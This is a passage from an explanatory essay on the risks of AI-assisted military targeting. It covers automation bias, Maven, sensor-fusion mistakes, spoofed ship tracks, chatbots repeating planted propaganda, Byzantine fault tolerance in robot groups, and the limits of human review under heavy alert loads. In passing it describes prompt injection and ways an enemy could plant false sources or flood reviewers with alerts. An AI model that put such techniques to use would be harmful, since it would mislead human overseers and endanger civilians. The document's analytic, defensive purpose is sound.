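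These participants were not soldiers, and the researchers stress that the task does not resemble real target identification. Participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. A crew that works with the same system for months might notice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with similar members of the public and found that the cadets' trust in AI advice was better calibrated. Training may not be enough, though. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that a system's displays contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

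Whether people defer to a machine may depend on what it is advising them about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often rejected a robot's moral advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Holbrook and colleagues found that people deferred most often when they were unsure of what they had seen, as most people are when they see a blurred shape in a drone video. An enemy would therefore probably have more success with a false detection than with a false moral argument.

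### AI systems that advise commanders

The Patriot's computer classified one object at a time for one crew. Newer systems combine reports from many sensors and help commanders decide what to attack. The best known is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. It shows reports from different sources on a shared map and helps staff choose targets and weapons. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports how widely it is used. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, who says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. Sharing one system saves work and avoids contradictions, but contradictions between separate systems can be a sign that a report is false, and a false entry in a shared system reaches everyone who uses it.

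The Ukrainian detection software trained on DELTA footage does a similar job. Language models are now part of the chain too. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that US Marines in the Pacific had used them to translate and summarise foreign news for intelligence reports.

Combining reports, or sensor fusion, creates a kind of error that no single sensor makes. The software gives each object a track number and has to decide which reports describe the same object. A mistake attaches accurate data to the wrong object. This may have happened in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Machine Failing* describes evidence that the ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about 4474, they heard that it was descending,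 as an attacker might, although the airliner was climbing. The crew may instead have misread a falling distance as a falling altitude.

It is unclear whether the newer systems make targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced AI there, and no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

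*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, added to the argument over AI targeting. But a school can end up on a target list because of an old map, a tired analyst or a faulty model. Neither Minab nor Somalia is evidence that an enemy manipulated the software.

### How false information gets in

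Before the Normandy landings, the Allies invented an army under General Patton so that Germany would defend the wrong coast. Starck and colleagues compare this deception to an attack on a model's data. The German analysts could reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because the Allies had supplied false evidence.

Attackers can forge a ship's position. In June 2021, public tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and sailing almost to the entrance of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. Somebody had put false reports into the tracking system, and nobody has proved who. Software that combined such data would have shown a NATO provocation that never happened.

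An enemy can also plant text for language models to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33 percent of its tests. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* put the figure at about 5 percent, and found that the problem arose mainly on topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. The lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use, since NewsGuard asked specifically about the network's false claims. But it may understate the risk for an intelligence officer, who often needs to know about a village or a bridge that no reliable outlet has ever mentioned. Along with false claims, planted text may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction intended for the model to follow.

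A third way to attack a robot is through friendly machines. Kott and Stump (2019), two US Army researchers, warn in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that a report from another robot may contain an honest mistake or a deliberate distortion by malware on that robot. The two look the same to the recipient. An attacker can also alter a message in transit between machines, as the experiments on ROS showed.

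A single false report becomes much more persuasive when it appears to come from several sources. Suppose that 1 percent of the buildings in a town are command posts, and that a command post is ten times as likely as any other building to be reported as one. Each independent report multiplies the odds that a building is a command post by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, then 100:99 and 1,000:99.

| Reports | Chance that it is a command post, if the reports are independent | If all of them repeat one source |
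|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |

An enemy may need to plant only one false post online. A news site copies the post, a language model summarises the site, and an analyst mentions the summary in a report. Software that counts these as three independent sources could put the chance that the post is true at 91 percent when it should be 9.

Researchers and propagandists have demonstrated each of these steps separately. There is no publicly documented case of an enemy steering a military AI system to a false target this way, though ordinary errors have repeatedly killed people. As with poisoned models, the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

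### Groups of robots with a liar among them

Robots that work in a group depend on each other's reports. They may have to agree on which target each will attack, or whether to turn back. A captured or faulty robot can disrupt this by sending different messages to different members.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out the limits of reaching agreement despite false reports in 1980, and two years later named this the Byzantine generals problem. In a group of three robots, A gives an order to B and C. B hears "go" from A, but C reports having heard "stop". Either C is lying about an honest order, or A gave them different orders. B can't tell which, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If B always obeys A, C must too, and a lying A can then make one go and the other stop. If they don't always obey A, a lying C can make B ignore an honest order.

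A fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, and each follows the majority. If A honestly sends "go" but D reports it as "stop", B still has two reports of "go" against one of "stop". If A is the liar and sends "go" to two robots and "stop" to the third, all three end up with the same set of messages and make the same choice.

In general, *n* robots that exchange unsigned messages can always reach agreement despite *f* liars only if

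*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A group of 10, 11 or 12 robots can therefore tolerate three that send false reports, and tolerating four takes 13 robots. The result assumes that every robot can reach every other one directly and that messages arrive within a known time.

Signed messages relax the limit, because C can't alter an order that carries A's signature. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can compare them and expose A. With signatures, a group can reach agreement despite any number of liars, but it still needs messages to arrive on time. Under jamming, a robot can't tell a silent liar from an honest robot whose radio has failed. If delays have no known upper bound until the jamming ends, the 3*f* + 1 rule applies even with signed messages.

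The theorem covers whether the robots agree, not whether what they agree on is true. If a spoofer shifts the satellite-derived positions of all ten robots by 1 km, they will agree on the wrong place even with no liar among them. When the reports are measurements, a liar's effect also depends on how the group combines them. If nine robots put a vehicle 2 km down the road and a liar puts it at 12 km, the average is 3 km, but the median, or middle value, is still 2 km. A smaller lie, such as 2.2 km, is harder to detect but does less damage.

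In 2023, Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo tested a way to limit the influence of robots that send false reports. Small wheeled robots had to estimate what share of a floor of black and white tiles was white. Each robot paid digital tokens to submit an estimate to a shared record. It got the tokens back with a bonus if its estimate was close to the group's, and lost them if it was an outlier. Robots that kept sending false values ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the result.

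Discounting outliers works well when every robot can inspect the same floor. On a battlefield, only one robot may be able to see a tank behind a hill, and its true report would look like an outlier. The method also discounts true reports if most of the robots send false ones. A flaw like the one in Unitree's robots could quickly compromise a majority, whereas the method assumes that only a few robots are ever compromised.

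A single captured robot might also pretend to be many. Stephanie Gil and colleagues at MIT showed in 2015 that robots can detect this by comparing the paths along which radio signals arrive, because the invented robots' messages all come from one transmitter. Giving each robot its own signing key is a simpler defense if the enemy can't copy the keys.

### Signatures, sources and second sensors

Robots can sign their reports the way commanders sign orders. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on autonomous weapons, points out that each sensor then has to store its private key safely, and that sending keys by radio is risky. A captured sensor with its key intact can sign false reports until somebody notices and cancels the key. A signature would not have saved the Tornado either, because the battery's own computer made the false classification.

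Recording where each piece of information came from can prevent the same report from being counted more than once. If every summary listed its original sources, software could detect that three reports came from one post. This fails whenever somebody retypes a fact without its source, which people under pressure often do. The record also can't show whether the original post was true.

An independent sensor can expose a false report. A webcam exposed the false voyage to Sevastopol, and checking the wider air picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew. Two drones with the same detector are not independent, because they are likely to make the same mistake about the same truck. Sending another machine to look also takes time, so it is more useful for checking a report of a building than a report of a missile that will arrive in a minute.

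### Thirty seconds per alert

Most armies promise that a person will make the final check. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The arithmetic supports them. If a system produces 600 alerts an hour and five reviewers share them, each reviewer gets 120, and the time for each alert is

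3,600 seconds / 120 = 30 seconds

With 600 reports an hour and five reviewers, each report gets 30 seconds, which is enough time to look at a picture and a label but not to ask a nearby unit what it can see. If a proper check takes three minutes, five reviewers can check 100 reports an hour, and checking all 600 would take 30 people working without breaks.

Suppose 12 of the 600 alerts are false, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the false ones when they spend three minutes on each alert but only 30 percent when they spend 30 seconds (these rates are invented). About one false alert an hour gets through if there are enough reviewers to spend three minutes on each, compared with about eight if there are only five reviewers, who have 30 seconds for each. An enemy who triggers another 300 alerts an hour cuts the five reviewers' time to 20 seconds per alert, even if they reject all the added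 alerts.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking information.

Reviewers would use their time better by checking only the alerts that propose a strike, because a mistaken strike can't be undone. If only 60 of the 600 alerts propose one, five reviewers have five minutes for each. The other 540 would go unchecked, so an enemy would try to get a real missile launcher labelled as a farm truck.

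Reviewers could also form their own opinion before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a pause for thought before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. Their own results give reason for caution, because participants always answered first and still changed their answer most of the time when the robot disagreed.

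An army can at least measure how well its reviewers do. Airports test their screening staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and a headquarters could similarly mix known false alerts with the real ones. If reviewers approve 15 of 50 test alerts, the commander knows that they miss about 30 percent of errors like those in the test. However, the tests add to the reviewers' load, and thirty an hour would cut the time for each alert from 30 seconds to under 29.
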